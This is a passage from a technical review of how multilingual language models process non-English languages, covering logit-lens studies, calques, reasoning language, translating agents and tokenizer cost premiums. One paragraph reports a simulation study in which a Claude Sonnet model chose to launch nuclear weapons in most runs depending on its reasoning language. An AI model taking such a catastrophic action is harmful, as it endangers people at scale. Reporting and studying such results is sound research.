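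A dominant language in the training data may itself encourage sharing between languages. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) tested this with two copies of English that the model had to treat as separate languages. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the model learned the rarer copy more than twice as efficiently, by the study's measure. Greater imbalance also made the model's internal representations of the two copies more alike. The copies have the same grammar and equally rich text, so the effect comes from dominance alone. Real languages differ from each other much more than these copies do, so the benefit for them could be smaller.

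### Models with two internal languages

Unlike entropy, the logit lens can show which words a shared space lies closest to. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used it on Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, three 13-billion-parameter models trained on very different amounts of Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training, mostly in Japanese, while LLM-jp's developers trained it on equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start. The team used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese in the same three tasks as Wendler and colleagues. To calculate the probability of a word with several tokens, they multiplied the tokens' probabilities.

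| Model | Training text | Internal language for Japanese answers | For French answers | For Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese | Both, with English stronger | Both, with English stronger |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English, half Japanese | Japanese | Mostly English | Mostly Japanese |

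Swallow's strong English signal is less surprising given that, counting Llama-2's original training, it learned from about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese, or about 20 times as much English. Of the three comparisons, the one between Swallow and Llama-2 shows the effect of training data most clearly, because Swallow started from Llama-2's parameters. Further training in Japanese brought Japanese into the middle layers without removing English.

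LLM-jp is harder to reconcile with the English-pivot hypothesis, because its middle layers favour Japanese words over English ones when it writes Chinese. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the output language. One result did not fit this conclusion, as Japanese was more prominent when Swallow translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese. They suspect that French–Chinese word pairs in Swallow's training text caused this, but could not check.

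The choice of words may exaggerate the role of Japanese in Chinese answers. The team selected pairs that are written differently in the two languages, but some share a character. "Music" is 音楽 in Japanese and 音乐 in Chinese, so any probability on 音 counts towards both. The whole Japanese word scores well only if the second character is Japanese too, so shared characters can't explain the entire effect.

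In Swallow, the step from English to Japanese was fairly uniform. Zhong and colleagues averaged the change in the hidden state between layer 26, where English usually led, and layer 40, the last, over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average to a layer-26 state turned the top words from English into Japanese. Most of the change fell in a small number of dimensions. The result fits Wendler and colleagues' idea of a concept space that lies closer to English words.

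Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, they tested one model with further training and one trained on a more balanced mixture from the start. On missing-word questions, most of the models with further training still relied mainly on English. Most of the balanced models relied on the language they specialised in and used little English. Lucie, a French and English model, sometimes favoured English words, perhaps because some of them are also French.

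Claire, a French model, had further training entirely in French, but its middle layers gave French words little probability in translation tests. A model's first training may therefore influence its internal language long after the mix of training languages has changed. The French and Arabic results are less certain than the Japanese ones because French shares words with English and the team could not fully check GPT-4's Arabic translations.

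The 2025 study also found that the internal language can change within one task, which an average over all the layers would miss. When a balanced model translated, the internal language closer to the source became prominent first, then the one closer to the target, and finally the target language itself. For a Japanese-centred model translating French into Chinese, the sequence would be English, Japanese, Chinese.

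These models come from different developers and differ in their tokenizers and amounts of training, so the mix of languages is not the only possible explanation. Still, the results point in the same direction. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* found that Qwen-3 turned to English at an earlier layer than Swallow did, and Bayazit and colleagues found a weak English signal in Apertus.

### English as a pivot in the training data

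Researchers also use "pivot" to describe a language's role in the training text. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) use it in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* to mean a language with plentiful text that helps a model learn other languages. They measured how well models predict text and answer test questions, not what happens in the middle layers, so a pivot in their sense may not be a language the model works through internally when it processes others.

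Researchers trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages. When they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, predictions in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the text, then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, predictions in those languages were largely unaffected, even with English at 60% of the text. The decline in the first experiment therefore came from having less text in the other languages, not from the presence of English. But the added English brought no clear benefit to the other languages either, and one would expect some improvement if a model needed English to organise them.

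Foroutan and colleagues also compared English and Russian as the pivot for Slavic languages and for languages written in Cyrillic. When the pivot made up half of the training text or less, the two worked about equally well. At 60% or more, Russian was slightly better. A mixture of both gave the best results overall. The researchers suggest that English text is broader and more varied, while Russian is closer to many of the target languages. The comparison suggests that another language with plenty of text can do much of what English does as a pivot, but it doesn't show how much either pivot helped, because every model had one.

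### Models that each learned one language

A model that learns five languages with one set of parameters may share features between them just to save space. Comparing models that each learned a single language is a way to check this. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues compared three BERT models, one trained only on English, one on Chinese and one on French. They ran about 1,650 matching sentences from *The Little Prince* through each.

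The coordinates of separately trained models are arbitrary, much as two maps of a city may have north at different edges. Before comparing the models, researchers look for the rotation that best fits one set of states onto the other:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' states for the same sentences. The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, so the fit leaves every distance and angle within a model unchanged.

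Zada and colleagues fitted the rotation on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The correlation between the rotated states, beyond that of untrained models, was 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. English and French were generally more alike than either was to Chinese. The models clearly converged somewhat, but a correlation of 0.154 is weak, and most of what they represent did not align.

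In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found much stronger similarity between Goldfish models, a family of small models that each learned one language. Their measure compares which sentences each model represents as similar to one another, and equals 1 when the patterns match exactly. Across 36 pairs of languages, it averaged 0.78 at the last layer for correctly matched translations, and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences of one language. It was 0.82 for English and German, and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Similarity also grew with the amount of training text. An audit of the other languages' training text found at most 0.1% English, so hidden English is unlikely to explain the similarity.

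Zhou and colleagues note that measures of this kind can depend heavily on a few directions with high variance, so they also took the English model's hidden state for a question about a capital city, rotated it and inserted it into the German model. They report that the German model switched to the English model's answer in most cases. One of their success measures counts any rise in the probability of that answer, which is a weaker result than a switch. By either measure, a model that learned only German could use a state computed by one that learned only English.

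A German-only model arranges meanings much as an English-only model does, and it can't have learned that arrangement through English. So when a German sentence and its English translation have similar hidden states in Llama-2, the similarity doesn't by itself show that the model turned the German into English. Researchers need the rotation to compare separately trained models because those models don't share a set of coordinates. Multilingual training provides a shared set, and Zada and colleagues needed no rotation when they compared languages within mBERT.

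It is less clear why sharing peaks in the middle layers. The platonic representation hypothesis is the idea that models converge on one representation of reality, whatever data they learn from. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) derives a peak near the centre of idealised networks and reports one in OLMo-3-7B for English and Polish. In the Goldfish models, however, similarity was about the same at every layer. The peak may depend on how researchers measure similarity, or it may be stronger when one model handles several languages.

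### Other languages also change English

If multilingual models simply mapped other languages onto English, training a model on Chinese as well as English should not change the positions of its English concepts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos tested this in *Double Trouble* (2026) with 40 matched models of 310 million parameters. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one of eight other languages. The researchers aligned pairs of models with a rotation based on 3,000 common English words, then located 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red to white or individual to collective.

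In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the English concepts more than changing the random starting point of an English-only model did. On average, this difference was largest in the middle layers. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model learned alongside English.

A bilingual model must either train for longer than an English-only one or see less English, so a single comparison can't rule out both of these as the cause of a difference between the models. Mukherjee and colleagues made both comparisons. The second language's effect on English was smaller when the models saw equal amounts of English, but it was still larger than the variation between English-only runs. For some languages the uncertainty was large, and each model learned from at most about 100 million tokens. Still, English and the other languages evidently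 influence each other, so the other languages help shape the middle layers rather than just passing through an English space there.

### What comes from the data and what from sharing

A shared space does not depend on English. It appears in a model trained without English, and much of its structure emerges even in models that each learned a single language. Learning several languages together places their meanings in common coordinates, so one feature can represent the same meaning in all of them.

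The mixture of training languages determines which words the logit lens finds in the middle layers and how reliably a prompt in a given language activates the features it needs. Llama-2's English readings result mainly from this mixture, since they give way to Japanese in LLM-jp. The mixture may also affect how much languages share features, as the experiment with copied English suggests that a dominant language makes sharing stronger. A useful next test would be to apply the logit lens to the no-English model, since Harrasse and colleagues have released their models. Its middle layers should still share features across languages, but because its four training languages are equally common, no single one should dominate the logit lens readings for every prompt.

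## English influence on wording, reasoning and actions

English-like states in the middle layers matter to users only if they affect what a model writes or does. Users do see signs of English, such as Portuguese that reads like a translation, or a model that works through a Hindi question in English, but training data could produce both directly. A model trained on a lot of Portuguese translated from English can reproduce that style without passing through English internally. We need to assume an internal English step only to explain behavior that English-heavy training data can't.

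### English constructions in other languages

French speakers say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello". An English speaker learning French might say "Je joue le violoncelle", which copies the English construction. Linguists call such a copy a calque.

Earlier studies had found similar English influence in models. Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky wrote in 2023 that multilingual BERT "has an accent", because it favoured English word order even in languages with free word order. In 2025, Guo, Conia and colleagues reported that newer models overuse English-like vocabulary and syntax when they write in other languages. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, tested for this influence more systematically with a dataset named CALQUE.

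Each item in CALQUE has four sentences. Two are the natural versions in English and another language, and the other two copy each language's construction into the other, as in "Je joue le violoncelle" and "I play of the cello". The English pair is a control, since a model that is generally bad at spotting odd sentences should fail on it too. The dataset covers 669 meanings about body parts, everyday activities and the senses, in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers, most of them the researchers, judged how strongly they preferred the natural version.

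The team then compared how probable 39 models found the two versions, using a score that corrects for length and word frequency:

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log p(S) - \log p_{\text{uni}}(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability the model gives to sentence $S$, $p_{\text{uni}}(S)$ is the probability we would expect from how common its tokens are, and $|S|$ is its length. A model fails on a pair if it scores the copied construction higher, so guessing would fail half the time. These are the failure rates, in per cent, for six of the models:

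| Model | English | French | German | Swedish | Chinese | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.1 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 45.9 | 57.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 7.5 | 16.1 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 61.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 6.4 | 21.8 | 45.9 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 6.0 | 34.8 | 64.5 | 49.5 | 41.8 | 41.0 | 65.9 |
| Swallow 13B | 6.2 | 28.9 | 66.2 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
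| Chinese Llama 2 13B | 4.4 | 24.3 | 62.9 | 54.1 | 41.2 | 63.6 | 70.0 |

In Portuguese, all six preferred the English construction in most cases. All 28 models that Nakai and colleagues class as English-centric scored "Eu lavei meu rosto" ("I washed my face") above "Eu lavei o rosto" ("I washed the face"), the version native speakers prefer.

But the test was easier in English. Native speakers strongly preferred the natural version in 86% of the English pairs, compared with 54% to 75% in the other languages. For example, "I play of the cello" is wrong in English, while "Eu lavei meu rosto" is just less usual in Portuguese. English kept a clear advantage when the team looked only at pairs with a strong preference, so the difference in difficulty explains only part of the gap.

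The failure rates also don't measure how often models write calques. The team chose its constructions partly because a small model, Tiny Aya, often got them wrong. Scoring bare sentences evidently doesn't suit some chat models, so the table leaves them out. Gemma 4 12B failed on 6.2% of the English pairs before instruction tuning and 52.8% after, though it is very unlikely to have lost its knowledge of basic English phrasing.

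Training data affects how well a model does in each language. Swallow and Chinese Llama 2 both started as Llama-2 and are the same size, but Swallow does better in Japanese and Chinese Llama 2 does better in Chinese. Swallow's Japanese failure rate of 37.8% is the lowest of all 39 models, even though the logit lens showed plenty of English in its middle layers. LLM-jp-3 is much larger and was trained on Japanese from the start, yet it did slightly worse. If an English pivot caused most of these errors, we would expect LLM-jp-3 to do better than Swallow, though the lens results in the previous section came from an older LLM-jp model.

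Nakai and colleagues also compared natural Japanese sentences with versions that copied constructions from each of the other six languages. Models favored the natural sentences less strongly when the copied construction came from English than when it came from another language, which a general insensitivity to unnatural Japanese would not explain. But Japanese text online probably contains far more translation from English than from Swedish, and the team did not separate the effect of translated training text.

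Translated training text is a plausible cause of English influence on wording. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that developers often use translated examples for instruction tuning because few languages have enough original ones. It cites evidence that models trained this way have a weaker preference for idiomatic language. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that model output resembles translated text, especially outside English. The models were better at avoiding the features that readers notice most, such as unnatural words, perhaps because people had rated their answers during training. The study does not establish whether the resemblance comes from the training data or from internal translation.

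In the models used for the patching experiments, word order did not pass through English. Calques are mostly a matter of grammar, so this result is some evidence against internal translation.

### The language of written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so readers can see when they use English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on translated problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 11 languages. Most of the models reasoned mainly in English. The largest Qwen3 model always answered in the user's language but did most of its reasoning in English, especially for Swahili. On INCLUDE, described in the earlier section on probes, it was the only model tested that reasoned entirely in the user's language. This shows that a model can reason in English for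 one task and not for another.

The drift away from the prompt's language is specific to reasoning. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that general-purpose models answered in the prompt's language more than 95% of the time across 18 languages. Reasoning models kept to the prompt's language much less reliably, especially in their reasoning. Telling a model which language to use helps only partly. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was told to use the target language. On the hardest mathematics problems, its final answers were at least 90% consistent with that language in all eight cases, but its reasoning fell below 90% in five.

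Making a model reason in the user's language lets the user read and check its reasoning, but can reduce accuracy. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites Tam and colleagues, who found that models made to do this lost accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning but gained accuracy on tasks about culture. Qi and colleagues found that the loss was largest in languages with little training data.

Models may perform worse when reasoning in other languages because they have had too little training in doing so. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes work that used further training to move a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish, with little reported loss in performance. It also notes that models sometimes fall back on Chinese rather than English. Both findings suggest that models reason best in the languages they were trained to reason in, and neither requires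 the middle layers to use English.

The language a model reasons in can also change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Changing only the prompt to Japanese lowered the rate from 93% to 80%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

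The written text seems to have influenced the model's decisions, as expected, since each new token depends on the text before it. If the model had always decided in English and then written its reasons in Japanese, the instruction should have made little difference. But the decisions were also very sensitive to the prompt. Without any instruction about reasoning, the launch rate in English was only 40%.

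### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may also reach an answer before its written reasoning does. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call this latent reasoning in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026). They measured it in 11 languages, using 250 school mathematics problems and three Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

To keep each model's reasoning in the language of the question, the researchers inserted a short phrase in that language just after the marker that opens the reasoning. They let the model finish, then kept only the first part of what it had written, from 0% to 100% of the sentences in steps of 10%. Finally, they closed the reasoning early and made the model give a number. A correct answer at this point could mean that the model had already solved the problem, or just that the answer had already appeared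 in the text. Their latent reasoning score allows for this:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here $a(r)$ is the model's accuracy when it can see a share $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that the visible text already contains. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems after seeing 30% of its reasoning, and the answer is already visible in a quarter of those cases. That point then counts for 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the results included:

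| Language | Average accuracy over all cuts | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 |

German comes close to English, while Swahili and Telugu are far behind. In the smallest model, the score was 0.38 for English and 0.08 for Swahili. On AIME problems, the score was no higher than 0.06 in any language at any model size, so this kind of reasoning seems to be limited to problems that take few steps.

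Some of the early answers come from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without written reasoning and changed one number in each. Given ten attempts at each changed problem, again without written reasoning, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of them in English and 47% in Japanese. About a tenth of the changes did not affect the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate memorisation.

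The score can also mislead when models differ in style. Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 0.11 in English and 0.18 in Swahili, though it wasn't better at Swahili. It often wrote the correct answer early and kept going, and a model earns no credit once the answer is visible.

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning follows a path centred on English. When they applied the logit lens, the correct numerical answer rose through the layers in much the same way in every language, but this doesn't show whether the path is English, because all the languages use the same digits. Hidden states for high-resource languages were more similar to the English ones, even when the answer was wrong. Swahili states were less similar to the English ones, whether the answer was right or wrong, and relatively closer to those of other languages.

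If the models needed English to solve these problems, their internal states should resemble those for English when they answer correctly in Swahili. Thai does show something like this, since its states were closer to English when the model answered correctly. The Swahili evidence fits reasoning through English no better than it fits a shared process that works less well with unfamiliar input.

### Agents that translate before they act

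Agents are models that carry out a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave agents the same tasks in different languages and compared the steps they chose. They collected 2.38 million runs from eight models in 41 languages. The agents could call five tools: Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish. The researchers recorded the calls but never executed them, so no agent received a translation.

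To compare two sequences of calls, they doubled the number of matching calls and divided by the combined length. Translate–Search–Finish and Search–Finish share two calls and have five in total, so they score 4/5, or 0.8. A model doesn't always repeat its own steps even in one language, so they also ran each task twice and used the agreement between the two runs as a baseline. When four of the larger models always picked the most probable token, their agreement across languages was 71% to 73% of that baseline. Much of this agreement is due to chance, since sequences from unrelated tasks scored about 0.56. After correction for chance, only 15% to 18% remained.

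In every benchmark adapted from existing datasets, these models used the Translate tool most, and about 99% of the characters in their written reasoning were plain Latin characters, even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil. To test whether working through English mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues either removed Translate or required it as the first step for non-English tasks.

Short sequences of calls tend to score higher for consistency across languages. For example, two agents that only call Finish agree perfectly. Removing Translate shortened the agents' sequences, which may help explain why it at first appeared to make them more consistent in all four models. Llama-4-Maverick's sequences shrank from 4.08 to 3.09 calls on average, while its agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

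The researchers therefore reweighted the data to compare sequences of similar length. They first adjusted the runs without Translate to match the lengths in the normal runs, then did the reverse. They trusted a result only if both adjustments gave the same sign.

| Model | Non-English runs that normally open with Translate | Change in agreement after removal | After matching lengths, both ways | Benchmarks where removal lowered agreement | Benchmarks where requiring Translate raised it |
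|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.020 | +0.002, +0.006 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | +0.023 | −0.043, −0.035 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | +0.055 | −0.051, +0.012 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | +0.062 | −0.023, +0.066 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that agents depend on the English pivot in proportion to how much they use it. Before running Llama-4 and Sarvam-M, they predicted that requiring Translate would help most where a model normally used it least, and the benchmark counts support this. The overall effect of removing the pivot is less certain. Gemma's agreement fell with both methods of matching sequence lengths, and Sarvam-M's barely changed. For Llama-4 and Qwen3, the two methods gave changes in opposite directions, so the conclusion for those models depends on the separate benchmarks. Matching lengths is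 also imperfect because removing the pivot changes the lengths, so sequences of equal length may come from different mixes of tasks.

Both effects also have a simpler explanation. If agents begin with Translate in both Hindi and Tamil, that shared step raises their agreement. Translate–Search–Finish and Translate–Calc–Finish have an agreement score of 0.67, which falls to 0.5 without the first call. Requiring translation adds a match wherever the step was missing. The experiment shows that translation makes the agents' steps more alike, but not that the agents would solve fewer tasks without it.

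In a further test, Mukherjee and colleagues told two models to write their thoughts in the language of the task. For languages with non-Latin scripts, Gemma did so in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam-M in 0.08%. Mukherjee and colleagues treat this as a failed manipulation, because it never produced the condition they wanted to study. They also infer that prompting cannot switch off the English pivot. That inference is too strong, because Liu and colleagues could reliably set the language of reasoning by placing a few words at its start, although they used other models.

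The agents' setup also favoured English, since their instructions and tool names were in English and the Translate tool could translate only into English. Under these conditions, an agent trained on English examples of tool use could well continue in English, regardless of how its middle layers process language.

### Whether translating the question helps

Users can also translate a question into English before they ask it, or tell the model to restate it in English first. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* examined how much to translate. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both. The instructions were always in English. One test, Belebele, asks about a short passage, while MMLU-ProX-Lite tests specialist knowledge with ten options per question. Accuracy for the groups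 of languages with less training data was, in per cent:

| Test and model | Languages | Original | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Llama | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 68.9 | 65.2 | 61.8 |
| Belebele, Llama | Urdu, Yoruba | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Belebele, Qwen | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 66.3 | 86.6 | 79.9 |
| Belebele, Qwen | Urdu, Yoruba | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, Llama | Urdu, Yoruba | 23.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
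| MMLU-ProX-Lite, Qwen | Urdu, Yoruba | 28.6 | 35.9 | 44.6 |

Using English nearly doubled Qwen's accuracy on the Urdu and Yoruba reading questions, as we would expect if the model can do the task but has trouble understanding the text. Any internal conversion into English must be incomplete, as Etxaniz and colleagues' results already suggested.

Translating only the question into English left the model to match it with a passage in another language, which the study found insufficient. Translating more of the text fixed more misunderstandings, but giving the model both the original and the translation sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The study therefore proposes starting with the original text and adding English only when the model's confidence looks unreliable.

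Llama scored higher on questions in Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili than on English translations of the same questions, but this result is doubtful. Belebele asks the same questions in every language, so questions fully translated into English should be about equally hard whichever language they came from. Qwen's English scores fit this, at 85% to 88% for all groups of languages. Llama's English scores were 82% for the high-resource group but 44% for Urdu and Yoruba, which suggests a problem with the setup rather than a strength in Bengali.

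Other cases are more convincing. On the school mathematics problems that Liu and colleagues used, the two smaller models were slightly more accurate on average in Chinese than in English (0.53 against 0.52 and 0.62 against 0.59). These models build on Qwen2.5, which comes from a Chinese company, so the amount of Chinese in the training text is a likely reason. The largest model was more accurate in English.

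On MMLU-ProX-Lite, Qwen's accuracy for Urdu and Yoruba was almost nine points higher when it saw each question in both the original language and English than when it saw only the English version. This suggests that the original contains something useful to the model that the English version lacks, but seeing a question twice may help in itself. A control with two English versions would show how much of the gain comes from the original language.

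## What tokenizers cost speakers of different languages

A question in another language can take several times as many tokens as its English translation. This difference comes from the tokenizer, which developers finalize before they train the model. Asking a question in both Urdu and English takes more than twice as many tokens as asking it in English alone. The extra tokens matter because companies usually charge by the token for access to their models, and because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once.

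### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. BPE starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a training text, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

Suppose the training text contains "in" four times, "rain" five times, "gain" twice, and "mvua", the Swahili word for rain, once. With room for four merges, BPE would make these:

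| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 11 | in |
| 2 | a + in | 7 | ain |
| 3 | r + ain | 5 | rain |
| 4 | g + ain | 2 | gain |

Every English word is now a single token, but "mvua" still takes four. Three more merges would make it a single token, but each of its pairs occurs only once, so English words fill the vocabulary first. If "mvua" had occurred 12 times, its pairs would have been merged first. The same competition occurs in real vocabularies, which hold 100,000 tokens or more.

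Some Swahili words would need fewer tokens because of the English merges. For example, "jina" ("name") contains "in", so it would take three tokens instead of four. The merges don't reduce the token count for a language written in another script.

Some scripts also need more merges than others. Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, has more than 130,000 entries, so most developers start from the 256 possible values of a byte rather than from characters. BPE can then represent any text. But the usual encoding, UTF-8, stores an unaccented Latin letter as one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter as two, and a Chinese or Burmese character as three, so BPE has to merge bytes to form a Burmese character before it can build a word. GPT-2 split the four-letter Bulgarian word "защо" ("why") into six tokens. In Shan, a language of Myanmar, one word for "you" consists of a consonant and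 three marks, which take up 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, while the English "you" is a single token.

### The token premium in price, space and time

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, gave the Bulgarian and Shan examples above and compared token counts for translations of the same sentences. The token premium of language $\ell$ with tokenizer $T$ is

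$$P_T(\ell) = \frac{\sum_i |T(x_i^{\ell})|}{\sum_i |T(x_i^{\text{en}})|}$$

Here $x_i^{\text{en}}$ is an English sentence, $x_i^{\ell}$ is its translation, and $|T(x)|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. A premium of 2 means the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English.

Some studies calculate a ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios, which gives short sentences as much weight as long ones. Suppose two English sentences take 5 and 20 tokens, and their translations take 15 and 30. Dividing the total token counts gives 45/25, or 1.8, while averaging the two ratios gives 2.25.

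Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, averaged ratios for 120 short texts that help beginners fix Python code. For Bengali, the average was 1.56 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.50 with Qwen2.5-7B's and 4.44 with Mistral-7B's. The table below shows the practical effects of such premiums. It uses GPT-4o's May 2026 input price of $2.50 per million tokens and a context window (the most tokens a model can handle at once) of 128,000, and it assumes a writing speed of 50 tokens per second.

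| | English | Bengali, premium 1.56 | Bengali, premium 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of input that takes a million tokens in English | $2.50 | $3.90 | $11.25 |
| Content that fits in the window, in English tokens | 128,000 | about 82,000 | about 28,000 |
| Time to write an answer of 300 English tokens | 6 seconds | 9.4 seconds | 27 seconds |

The $11.25 is hypothetical because it combines GPT-4o's price with the premium of other tokenizers. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are open models that people can run on their own computers. A Bengali speaker who does so avoids the bill but needs more memory and waits longer.

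The extra charge is small for short requests. Roy and colleagues put it at 7 cents per thousand requests for Bengali with GPT-4o, which implies that their texts averaged about 50 tokens in English. The charge matters more for services with many users and for long conversations. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) simulated an agent that resends its whole history every turn and adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens each time. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 on longer ones. If French takes 1.41 times as many tokens as English, a French conversation reaches the higher price at turn 29 and an English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. The total surcharge for French peaks at 112%, then falls to 51% by turn 80. The simulation leaves out caching,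 which lets providers charge less for text they have already processed.

A model writes one token at a time, so writing time grows roughly in proportion to the premium. Reading time is harder to predict. Attention compares positions with one another, so its work grows with the square of the length, or about 20 times for a premium of 4.5, while the work in other parts of the model grows only in proportion to length. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a small encoder, total time rose roughly linearly with length. Shan had about 19 times as many tokens as English but took not quite twice as long, so much of the time must have been fixed overhead.

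### The 2023 studies

Petrov and colleagues used FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia with human translations into 200 languages. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, the premium was 1.48 for Portuguese, 1.60 for French, 3.04 for Arabic, 12.48 for Odia and 15.05 for Shan. Premiums varied less between languages with tokenizers for multilingual models, but all five that the team tested still had premiums above 2.5 for some languages.

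Tokenizers built for other languages also encoded English in relatively few tokens. CamemBERT, a French model, needed 1.20 times as many tokens for English as for French, but 1.59 times as many for Catalan, which is much closer to French than English is. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this is because documents in other languages contain a lot of English.

*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined how the premium affects price and quality in 22 languages. Summarising news articles with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English. ChatGPT's window then held 4,096 tokens, and most of the Telugu and Amharic test articles left no room for even one worked example in the prompt. Adding examples improved ChatGPT's results in most other languages, so Ahia and colleagues suspect that speakers of these two got worse answers than they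 could have, but they couldn't test this. Examples did not help BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model. A window of 128,000 tokens largely solves the problem of fitting examples into the prompt, but the higher price remains.

### Premiums in 2026

GPT-4o's tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4's, and OpenAI also uses it for the GPT-5 family. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured both tokenizers on Indian languages. The premium for Hindi fell from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 with GPT-4o's. It fell from 5.90 to 1.72 for Bengali and from 8.94 to 1.95 for Malayalam. Odia's premium fell by a smaller proportion, from 12.48 to 5.01. For Santali written in its own script, Ol Chiki, the premium rose from 12.76 to 13.72.

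Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found a similarly uneven improvement across 31 languages. Amharic fell only from 9.99 to 6.76 between the same two tokenizers. The four studies from 2026 used different texts:

| Study | Text | Tokenizers | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | 120 texts about Python errors | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B | Five besides English |
| Serval | 1,997 sentences of news; the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for regional languages | Seven in current use | 124 translations of the news, plus regional languages of France |
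| Arimbur and colleagues | 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200 | Nine, including four from the Indian company Sarvam | 25 combinations of language and script |
| Câmara | 27 articles of the Universal Declaration | Seven from 2023 and 2024 | 31, including English |

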